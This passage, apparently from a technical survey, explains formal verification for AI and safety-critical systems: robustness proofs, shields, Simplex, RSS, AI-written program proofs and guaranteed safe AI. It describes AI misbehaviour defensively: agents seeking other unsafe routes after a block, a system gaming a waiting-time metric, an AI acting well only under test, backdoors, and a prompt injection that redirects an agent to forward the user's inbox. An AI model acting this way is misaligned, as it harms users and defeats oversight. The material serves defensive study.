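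A car's network must recognise every pedestrian, which is a much broader property than local robustness. A local robustness proof covers only a tiny box of images around one labelled photograph. If the pedestrian takes one step, pixels at the edge of the coat change to the colour of the road behind, and the new image falls far outside the box. Even with ten thousand such proofs, the next image from the camera will almost certainly be outside every box. Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels, so there is no exact input region over which to prove the broader property. Robustness also doesn't show that a network is useful, since one that labelled every image "pedestrian" would pass every robustness test on pedestrian photographs.

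Researchers have tried to define regions closer to real variation. One competition benchmark covers images a camera could record as it moves slightly in a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 properties, but the movements are on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another benchmark connects the network to an image generator and varies the generator's five inputs, one of which sets the distance to a vehicle ahead. A proof then covers every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, but it doesn't cover vehicles in fog if the generator never produces them. The generator also becomes part of the trusted base.

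Text has a similar difficulty. For the sentence classifiers in the table, researchers took questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, rephrased each one in many ways and converted the versions into lists of 30 numbers. Each input region is the smallest box around one question's lists. Verifiers found counterexamples in 61% of the boxes. However, a counterexample is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any sentence a person could write, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box. The 61% therefore doesn't measure how often the classifiers would miss real users' questions, and that rate could be higher or lower.

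### What an industrial team could specify

Engineers at the defence company Elbit Systems met this problem with a wildfire detector for aircraft. *veriFIRE* (Amir, Freund and colleagues, 2022) describes the project, a collaboration with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. One neural network picks out suspicious spots in data from infrared sensors, and a second decides whether each spot is a fire. The team wanted to prove that the second network would detect any wildfire in any image, but found this hard to state rigorously. Local robustness was easy to state, but potential clients had little interest in it.

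The clients did want an assurance that if the system detects a small fire in some scene, it will also detect a stronger one there. The team could write this down because of how it made its training data. A simulator adds an artificial fire signal s to a recorded background b. A fire in its early stages is smaller than one pixel, so simple addition is a good approximation. Let N be the network's score, which triggers the alarm above a threshold, and let k be the strength of the fire. The network is consistent for s and b if

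N(b + k₁·s) ≥ N(b + k₂·s) whenever k₁ ≥ k₂.

For a single signal and background, only k varies, so the input region is exact. Amir and colleagues also define a global version, which covers every signal and every background and is much harder to prove. They leave the proofs of these specifications to future work.

Consistency would rule out a failure in which the alarm stops as a fire grows. It does not guarantee that the alarm ever starts, since a network that scored every scene zero would also be consistent. Elbit would still have to measure the miss rate on real fires.

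The property also compares two runs of one network, which the competition's original specification language could not express directly but a new version, released in 2026, can. One of the first benchmarks to use the new version contained 50 queries about whether ACAS Xu outputs always move in the expected direction as an input changes, and four verifiers found counterexamples to all 50. Networks don't automatically learn this kind of regularity from examples.

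Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, had more success with networks that predict how long a mechanical part will last. The networks' inputs are sensor readings, so engineers can write conditions such as "if these readings lie in these ranges, the predicted life must lie in that range". Seven verifiers settled all 62 conditions, of which 45 held and 17 failed.

### Making proofs affordable

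Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found that scaling to large models and the scarcity of real-world validation were persistent problems. One response to the scaling problem is to train networks to be easier to verify. Certified training reduces the error on each image, as ordinary training does, and also the worst error that the computed bounds allow in the box around the image. This second step pushes the network towards weights that give tight bounds.

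This lowers accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for six networks trained with a leading method. Four were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and two on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. Standard accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which α,β-CROWN also proved local robustness within 1,000 seconds per image.

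| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

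Networks not trained for certification exceed 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the certified networks mislabel more than 40% of unaltered images at ε = 8/255, which is still a small change. That loss of accuracy would be unacceptable in a pedestrian detector, even in exchange for a guarantee about tiny pixel changes. At ε = 2/255, the wide network labels more images correctly than the normal one, but fewer come with a proof, at least partly because the verifier ran out of time more often.

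Randomised smoothing gives a weaker guarantee but works for networks of any size, since it only needs to run them. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard result in 2019. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the top answer has probability p > ½, that answer stays the same for every image within a distance

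R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. With σ = 0.25, pixel values from 0 to 1 and p = 0.9, R is 0.32. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that permits a change of about 1.5/255 in all of them at once, or a larger change in a few.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the engineer estimates it from, say, 100,000 noisy copies and uses a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of relying on an overestimate of p. The guarantee applies only to the vote, so the deployed system has to take the vote too. Running a network many times for each camera frame may be too slow for a car. Noise also makes images harder to recognise. Cohen and his co-authors certified 49% of test images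 at a distance of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

The remaining approach is to keep the network small and give it measured inputs, such as position and speed, so the input region can include every state the machine might be in. One competition benchmark has 12 networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Each is built around a safety certificate, which is a learned function that marks some of a machine's states as safe. The verifier must prove that every marked state obeys the safety constraint and that the controller never takes the machine from a marked state to an unmarked one. If both are true, a machine that starts in a marked state stays safe for as long as it runs. Three verifiers settled all 12 cases, and half of the certificates failed.

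The 275-parameter drone controller is another example. Its designers also trained a function V whose value should fall at every step as the drone settles into its target position, and the verifier checks this for every state in a region around the target. The proofs succeeded for 68 of the 80 regions tested. To keep verification simple, the designers replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to approximate them, so the proof applies to a real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate. A camera network can't be made this small without losing its ability to recognise things, so designers usually treat it as a component with a measured error rate.

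## Proving the software around a model and letting it overrule the model

When engineers can't prove that a neural network steers a machine correctly from camera images, they can add a smaller component with the power to overrule it, and prove that this component keeps the machine within a safety rule whatever the network does. The proof assumes that the smaller component has correct information about the machine and its surroundings. A bad network may still make the machine slow or clumsy.

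### Switching to a simpler controller

Lui Sha set out the classic version of this design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It pairs a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify, which today would often be a neural network, with a simpler, less capable controller that is proven to keep the machine safe. Decision logic, which also needs a proof, passes on the complex controller's commands while that is safe and otherwise switches to the simple controller. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated main flight controller and a second one based on the older control laws of the 747.

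The decision logic must switch to the simple controller while the machine is still in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the simple controller could take over and keep the machine safe from then on. If the logic waited until the machine broke the rule, the simple controller might be unable to help. Because the logic runs only at intervals, it must also switch whenever the complex controller could take the machine out of that region before the next check.

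Suppose a cart drives towards a wall at 2 m/s. The simple controller only brakes, at 4 m/s², so it needs v²/(2b) = 0.5 metres to stop. The logic checks the cart every 0.1 seconds, and the motor can accelerate it at up to 2 m/s². Before the next check, the cart could cover 0.21 metres and reach 2.2 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 0.605 metres. The logic must therefore switch to the simple controller if the wall is less than 0.815 metres away. A rule that switched at 0.5 metres would fail, because the cart could pass that point just after a check and keep accelerating until the next one. Checking every 0.01 seconds would let the complex controller stay in charge until the wall was about 0.53 metres away.

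As with Thumm and Althoff's arm, induction from one check to the next shows that if the cart starts in a recoverable state, it stays safe for the whole run. The proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so engineers can retrain or replace the controller without redoing it. Changing the cart, however, can invalidate the proof. If a heavy load cuts the cart's braking to 3 m/s², the switch has to come at 1.02 metres, and the old threshold of 0.815 metres allows a collision.

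Simplex also needs a simple controller that can always take a safe action. A cart can simply stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its simple controller must be able to fly it, which is much harder to prove. A car can stop too, but stopping in the fast lane of a motorway creates a new danger. The designers must also decide when to return control to the complex controller. If that happens at the same threshold as the original switch, the machine may flip between the two controllers many times a second, so designers usually make the system wait until the machine is well inside the recoverable region.

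### Shields computed from a rule

A shield, like the one on Thumm and Althoff's robot arm, intervenes on individual actions. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues showed how to compute a shield automatically from a formal rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to systems that learn by trial and error.

The engineer supplies the rule and a model that lists the machine's possible states, the actions available in each, and everything the surroundings might do in response. The program first removes every state that breaks the rule. It then removes every state in which no action is certain to avoid the states already removed, and repeats this step until there are no more states to remove. In each state that remains, at least one action leads only to remaining states, and the shield permits every such action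 and no others.

The repetition matters because a state can make a crash unavoidable even if the robot can get through the next step safely. Suppose a robot moves along a row of floor squares towards a wall at 0 to 3 squares per step, and can change its speed by at most one at the start of each step. At speed 3 with two free squares ahead, it can avoid an immediate crash only by slowing to 2. It is then against the wall at speed 2, can slow only to 1, and crashes in the next step. The program first removes "speed 2, no free squares", because every action there ends in a crash. In the next round it removes "speed 3, two free squares", because slowing to 2 leads to the state it has just removed.

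Later rounds remove nothing else. The robot needs at least one free square at speed 2 and at least three at speed 3. With three free squares at speed 2, the shield lets it slow down or hold its speed, but not speed up. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to connect a shield to a learned model. The shield can give the model a list of permitted actions to choose from, or let the model choose and replace any unsafe choice.

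A shield of this kind blocks no more than the rule and the model of the surroundings require, but the program has to cover every state. Ten quantities with 100 possible values each make 10²⁰ states, too many to check one by one. Thumm and Althoff avoid this by checking only the next small piece of movement while the arm runs. The proof also covers only the events included in the model of the surroundings, so it doesn't cover someone pushing the robot forward a square if the model leaves this out.

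### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies the same reasoning to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS turns ordinary driving rules into formulas that a program can check before it carries out a planner's commands. Its best-known formula gives the smallest safe gap behind another car:

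d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, t its response time, a its maximum acceleration during that time, and b its guaranteed minimum braking. The car ahead has speed u and brakes at no more than B.

Suppose both cars are driving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the one ahead brakes at 8 m/s². The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at 2 m/s² in the meantime. It covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s, then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The car ahead stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be at least 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 metres. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the car behind stays faster than the car ahead until it stops, so the gap is smallest at that point. The result is close to the two-second gap that driving instructors recommend, which is 40 metres at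 this speed.

When u = 0, the car ahead is stationary and equivalent to a wall, so the formula gives the same 0.815 metres as for the cart. RSS also works by induction. When the gap falls below d, the car behind has to start braking within its response time, and the formula guarantees that this is early enough.

The result depends heavily on the assumed limits:

| Change to the example | Required gap |
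|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Car behind takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| Car behind manages only 3 m/s² on a wet road | 58.8 m |
| Car behind is sure to manage 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| Car ahead never brakes harder than 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| Car ahead stops dead | 65.4 m |

The case in the last row can happen, since a car that runs into a stationary lorry stops in almost no distance. But if drivers always assumed the worst, they would all have to keep 65 metres apart, and other cars would constantly move into the space. RSS therefore requires people to agree on what counts as reasonable behaviour, which can't be derived mathematically. The word "responsibility" is there because RSS aims to ensure that a car following the rules never causes a collision, though others can still hit it. If a driver cuts in 15 metres ahead, the car behind is not at fault for the short gap, but it has to brake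 until the gap is long enough again.

The proof is about the true gap, but the car has only an estimate of it. As with the warehouse scanner, a margin covers a bounded error: if the estimate is never off by more than 2 metres, the car can brake at 42.4 metres. Errors in speed need a larger margin. If the car ahead is doing 18 m/s and the sensors report 20, the gap should be 45.1 metres, not 40.4. A margin doesn't help if the perception system misses the car ahead altogether.

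### What it costs to prove the code

The component that overrules the model is a program, whether it is a switch, a shield or a distance check. A correct formula does not help if the program that evaluates it crashes or reads a speed from the wrong place in memory. Until recently, few teams had the resources to prove whole programs correct.

The usual benchmark for the effort of verifying software is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with one another. Its developers proved in 2009 that the C code does what its specification states. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof and about half a working day for each line of code.

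Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change these economics because language models are unusually well suited to writing proofs. A model that invents a false step does no harm, because the proof checker rejects the step and the model tries again. The argument has held up well, although the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepted in 2026 shows that a checker's settings matter.

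An early measurement comes from Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore, who verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. The borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data. According to slides from Lean, the work produced 39,000 lines and took 27 working days with two Claude models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The estimate without AI was five to six months, roughly four to five times as long. The models repaired broken proofs and applied established patterns to new cases. Sergey still had to supply the strategy when a proof needed a new idea, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days.

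In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported proofs on a much larger scale. They began with fuzz tests from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software. In each test, a short program passes the fuzzer's bytes to a library. The zlib test ran 105 million times, which could cover at most 2.4% of all four-byte inputs. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests into statements about every input, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 libraries.

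EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that Claude wrote for 239 entry points. They show that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). The kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked the proofs. The project took a few weeks.

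The proofs are very long. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. At that size, 239 programs would need only 143 million lines, so the 600,000 figure is probably a typical case rather than an average. It works out to about 33 lines of proof per machine instruction, and more per line of C, since one line usually compiles to several instructions.

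The work also turned up hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. In a buffer overflow, a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it, which attackers can often exploit. Claude wrote patches for the bugs it found. If a library had to be patched before it could be proved correct, the proof covers only the patched version, so anyone still running the old one has no guarantee.

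The proofs have substantial limits. They apply to programs built for RISC-V, a processor design that few phones or servers use, and they rely on a model of how the processor and Linux behave. Each program runs as a single thread, contains all its libraries and has a fixed memory budget. The model does not cover faulty hardware, libraries loaded at run time or threads that interfere with one another. Attempts to prove some entry points failed, and Anthropic is publishing only the specifications for these. The most important limit is that a program can be free of crashes and still give wrong results. A distance check that returned 20.4 metres instead of 40.4 would satisfy the no-crash property on every input.

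The same project produced two smaller correctness results. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the other 850 or so were known edge cases.

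In November, Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof Code verified security properties of a program built on libsignal, the code library behind the Signal messaging app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof in four weeks, a line count it takes from the paper. The company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives "over three million lines". The discrepancy matters little for trust in the proof, because Lean's kernel checks every line.

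People have to read only the trusted base, about 26,000 lines that define the security properties and the behaviour of the processor's instructions. That is 250 times shorter than the proof, but three times as long as all of seL4's C code. But other projects can reuse the part that describes the processor, and engineers can test it against real chips.

The agents marked about 1% of the code for closer human review. The team also put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and Lean confirmed that each version broke one of the security theorems. This shows that the theorems are strong enough to rule out some faulty programs.

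The verified program is a small command-line tool for messages between two people. The proofs don't cover the rest of libsignal or key generation, and weak keys would undermine the guarantees. Against attackers with ordinary computers, the proofs show that messages stay confidential and authentic, and that other messages stay protected when an attacker steals a key. These results assume that the underlying cryptographic functions are as strong as cryptographers believe. Against a future quantum computer, the team proved only that the initial key exchange stays secret, using a method that treats the cryptographic functions as ideal.

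| | seL4 | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 239 test programs from 123 libraries | One test program built on libsignal |
| Property | The code does what its specification states | No crash on inputs under 64 MB | Selected security guarantees |
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | About 180 million | About 6.5 million |
| Time | 20 person-years | A few weeks | Four weeks |

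Dividing one column by another would be misleading. Many agents can work at once, so four weeks may involve an enormous amount of computing. Machine-written proofs also tend to be needlessly long, and the absence of crashes is a much weaker property than the one seL4's developers proved. Still, whole-program proof is no longer out of reach for nearly every maker of warehouse robots, as it was at 20 person-years, now that it can take a few weeks. The decision logic of a Simplex system is also usually much smaller than libsignal.

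Both of the newer projects worked on compiled machine code, so their proofs don't depend on trusting the compiler. A proof at that level also has to account for everything included in the program, whereas the proof of Lean's zlib did not cover the Lean runtime, where kirancodes.me describes a buffer overflow. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a similar proof for x86, the processor family in most servers and desktop computers. The proof covers a complete Linux program and its standard C library, and Leip's security firm, Zellic, believes it is the first published proof of this kind. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but many more machines use it.

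When proofs take less work, most of the remaining work is in the specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a post by Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of a software kit for building agents and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run doesn't establish that the code is correct, because the model also chose what to prove. They work for a company that sells verification, so they stand to gain from this argument, but researchers' measurements of unfaithful translations in Lean and Verus support it.

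### Agents that act through software

A language model agent can send an email or delete a file only by outputting a tool call, which ordinary software then carries out. That software is a natural place for a component that can overrule the model, much like the decision logic in a Simplex system.

Prompt injection is one reason to want such a component. An agent reads web pages, emails and documents, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. Suppose a user asks an agent to send meeting minutes to Priya, whose address is in the meeting notes. Someone who can edit the notes adds a line telling the agent to forward the user's whole inbox. A language model receives the request and the notes as one stream of text and may follow the instructions in both.

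CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), keeps the two apart. One model sees the user's request but not the notes, and writes a short program to find Priya's address in the notes, fetch the minutes, and send them to that address. A second model reads the notes, but it has no tools and can only return a value, such as an address. The hidden line about the inbox can't add a step, because the first model fixed the steps before the second read the notes.

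The attacker could still replace Priya's address with another one. To prevent that, CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, labels every value with where it came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against a security policy. The policy might allow the minutes to go only to people who attended the meeting, and have the interpreter ask the user about anyone else.

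Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of office, travel and banking tasks for agents. It completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without any defence. Part of this loss comes from the design. If a user writes "do whatever the email from my manager asks", CaMeL can't plan the task because the only model that reads the email can't make plans. The guarantees follow from how the system is built, so they depend on the interpreter and the policies being correct. They don't cover what the reading model writes, so an attacker who can't redirect an email may still be able to distort a summary.

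A computer-checked proof can replace the argument from design. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of PocketFlow, a minimal framework that passes a model's requests to tools. Their proof treats the model as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the permitted type at any time. They define an abstract machine that enforces a policy and prove that no sequence of actions can make it break that policy. They then show that every step of the framework corresponds to a step of the abstract machine, so the framework obeys the policy too. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks the proof.

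The trusted base therefore includes the policy, Dafny, a small piece of code that passes on the model's actions, and the assumption that every outside effect goes through the framework, but not the model or its training. The proof doesn't cover an agent that can reach the network another way or one that exploits a bug in the operating system. Moon and Varshney mention a recent flaw in the Linux kernel that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits the damage if something the proof depends on fails. Proofs at an agent's boundary also don't cover properties of content, such as whether the model's writing is truthful.

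Blocking unsafe actions doesn't by itself make an agent complete its tasks safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safety for agents. It measures success by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without ever breaking the safety rule. In one of the studies, on agents that carry out transactions for customers, a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions. But in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes after a block. The review calls this loss the verifier tax.

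Part of the gap arises because the chance that an unsafe action gets through grows with each attempt. If an agent attempts ten unsafe actions during a task, and each has an independent 94% chance of being blocked, the chance that all ten are blocked is only 54%, and the agent still has to finish the task. A sound shield would block every unsafe action that its rule covers, so the study doesn't show that proved shields fail. But a shield guarantees only that some safe action is always available, and that action may not help the customer.

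The contrast with CaMeL, which lost 7 percentage points, suggests that the tax depends on the design. CaMeL's model plans within the restrictions from the start, whereas a filter of single actions interrupts a plan made without them. But the two experiments used different tasks and kinds of rule, so the comparison is only weak evidence. Dantas and colleagues stress that the evidence for the tax comes from a single study and needs independent replication. They gave seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest grade for certainty, which means that further studies will probably produce quite different numbers. They also found that monitoring agents as they run is the most mature way to enforce rules. It reduced unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents, but its guarantees cover only one or a few steps ahead.

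Checking only a short way ahead is a serious weakness when stopping is not safe. If an agent cancels a customer's flight and a filter then blocks the new booking, the customer is stranded, even though each decision may have followed the rules. A shield computed backwards would block the cancellation unless a permitted booking was certain to be available. Computing it requires a model of what the airline's system and the customer might do next, just as the shield for the robot on the floor squares required a list of everything that could happen there.

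## Extending proof to the outside world

Some researchers hope to model power grids, laboratories and road traffic well enough to prove that AI systems are safe within them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave this approach its name. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett, who helped develop Reluplex.

Guaranteed safe AI has three components. A world model predicts how the AI system's actions affect the world outside the computer. A safety specification defines which of those effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The warehouse arm has a small version of each. Its world model is that people walk at up to 1.6 m/s and that the brakes deliver a deceleration of 5 m/s². Its specification is the one-metre rule,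 and its verifier is whoever checks the stopping inequality.

### The case against relying on tests

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that finding no serious failure in testing doesn't quantify the risk. Evaluators spent months testing ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. The paper adds that someone could plant a backdoor that testers would find practically impossible to detect without knowing the trigger. A test fleet that drives a million miles without an intervention supports a low failure rate, but only while conditions stay the same. If other drivers get used to driverless cars and become more aggressive around them, the figure no longer applies. A capable AI might also recognise a test and behave well only during it.

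Their model for a better approach is bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson makes a similar comparison but draws a different lesson. Structural engineers use models to estimate how much force a building or bridge can take, whereas proponents of guaranteed safe AI add a formal specification and hope for very strong proofs. Dickson would find rough estimates of failure rates much more reasonable than a guarantee that complex software in the physical world never fails.

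One of the 2024 paper's co-authors answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The co-author's reply to this objection is that a guarantee can be a bound, such as "there is at most a 1% chance that this component exceeds 15°C". The original definition allows such bounds, and both sides accept them. They disagree about whether anyone can build a model good enough to make the bounds trustworthy.

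Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives some of the grades.

| Component | Low grade | Middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
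| Safety specification (0–7) | 2: ordinary language interpreted by an AI | 4: formal logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 5: automated attacks guided by the system's internal states | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

A warehouse arm that stops for any object has a specification at level 3. If it has to recognise people, the specification moves to level 4, because "person" is a learned predicate. The higher level means that the specification is more ambitious, but the proof also depends on the learned predicate. The paper considers only verifiers at levels 8 to 10 strong enough. At level 8, a verifier that stops early can still provide a measure of how much of the space of possibilities it has left unchecked.

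### Models of biology and society

The most common objection is that nobody can model a human body or a society accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can leave out whatever it can't predict, as long as it doesn't rule out anything that could happen. For a person, the model can define a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must prove safety for all of them. Thumm and Althoff's robot arm uses a model like this, which includes only a limit on how fast people's joints move and no theory of why they walk where they do.

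However, a cautious model can leave very few actions provably safe. Suppose a car must allow for any pedestrian two metres from its path stepping out at 2 m/s. The pedestrian reaches the path after one second. If the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 8 m/s², it can stop within that second only from 4 m/s (14 km/h) or less. At any higher speed, a pedestrian could step out at some distance where the car can neither stop short nor get past in time. Under this model, the car could be proved safe beside a busy pavement only at 14 km/h or less. To let it go faster, the designers must assume that most pedestrians stay put, and that assumption comes from observing pedestrians.

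Biology raises the same difficulty. One of the paper's proposed applications is a DNA synthesiser that provably refuses to make dangerous sequences. Dickson's objection, as summarised in the reply, is that predicting a virus's virulence would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level. According to the reply, a guarantee that a virus cannot infect people needs much less. It is enough to compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Each comparison involves a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius.

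This would rule out some useful gene therapies too, so the author suggests building a library of antibodies against the flagged proteins and refusing only the sequences for which no antibody works. The author admits that the proposal is beyond current capabilities. It also covers only harm that involves entering cells. Cholera bacteria make people ill with a toxin without having to enter their cells, so a synthesiser that screened only for cell entry could approve the gene for such a toxin. The original paper's specification for the synthesiser also covers toxic substances, which would require further models.

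Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that an AI could threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean the world is predictable enough to model. But a model good enough for one plan to succeed may not be good enough for a guarantee, which has to cover every plan the system might choose. The AI's model might also be a neural network that no human could audit.

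The reply acknowledges that the approach has limits in open domains. The approach suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is much less suited to problems that depend on what particular people do, and according to the reply, it is not a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open to specify. Traffic lies in between. The 2024 paper proposes a full specification for a listed set of driving scenarios, and a backup system that keeps to a smaller core of rules everywhere else.

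### Defining harm

Even a perfect model of the world wouldn't determine which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it. The rule could instead forbid advice the chatbot believes is harmful, but enforcing it would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. People also disagree about whether borderline advice is harmful.

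A quantity that is easier to check can stand in for harm, as "any object in the zone" stands in for "a person in danger". Such stand-ins can fail when an AI optimises against them, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Suppose a hospital tells a scheduling system to keep recorded waiting times under four hours. The system could comply by registering patients later. Learned concepts have the same weakness. If a planner searches millions of possible actions for one that a harm detector accepts, it may find one that the detector misclassifies as harmless, even if such errors are rare in ordinary use.

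One proposal in the reply is to mark certain physical states as off limits instead of defining harm in general. For example, a grid controller might have to keep every line below its rated current. Another option is to require only that the system stay where a simpler backup controller could still bring it to safety, as in a Simplex architecture. This works when engineers already know which states are dangerous. It is much less clear how to do it for some applications in the original paper, such as a household robot whose specification includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans".

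Dalrymple and colleagues point out that almost every approach to AI safety needs some formal statement of what the system should do. Writing it down at least lets regulators and the public dispute it. Some specifications will turn out to be impossible to write well, and a developer who tries to write them can discover this before deployment.

### The true starting state

A proof about what will happen must start from a description of the present. Dickson objects that this would require detailed and complete data about the relevant parts of the world, which sensors don't supply. His argument is strongest against proofs that simulate one exact course of events, because small errors in the starting data can grow.

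Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, points out that simulating a system forward is only one way to prove things about it, and gives the example of a weight on a spring. Let the weight have mass m, the spring stiffness k, the distance from rest x and the speed v. Without outside forces, the energy

E = ½·m·v² + ½·k·x²

never increases, so the weight never gets further from rest than √(2E/k). Suppose m is 1 kilogram and k is 100 newtons per metre, and sensors show only that the weight is within 0.1 metres of rest and moving at no more than 1 m/s. Then E is at most 1 joule, and the weight will never be more than about 0.14 metres from rest. Nobody has to know where it started or compute its path.

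The argument holds only if the model includes every outside force, since a child who pushes the weight adds energy. The true state must also lie within the range that the sensors report. A camera that misses a pedestrian violates this condition, so engineers need some bound on how often and how badly perception fails. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem even for perfect physics, because whether a molecule is poisonous depends on what human cells contain, which people have to learn by observation.

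Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. In his example, engineers had a guarantee that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would run as designed, but the guarantee didn't cover a short circuit or a faulty transistor. The 2024 paper acknowledges that attackers have broken formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. It proposes proving properties of the hardware too, starting with simple sensors and memory. The reply adds cryptographic checks that tie a proof to a particular device. Physical parts would still need testing under both proposals, because they can be faulty or wear out.

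### Proofs that go stale

A model that is accurate today may be wrong next year, and a powerful AI can itself change the world that the model describes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Suppose a controller acts ten times a second and ε is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is 96.5% for an hour, 42% for a day and 0.2% for a week. The true probability may be much higher, since many modelling errors are harmless. But to guarantee 99.9% for a week, ε would have to be below about one in six billion, and someone would need to justify that figure with evidence about the real world.

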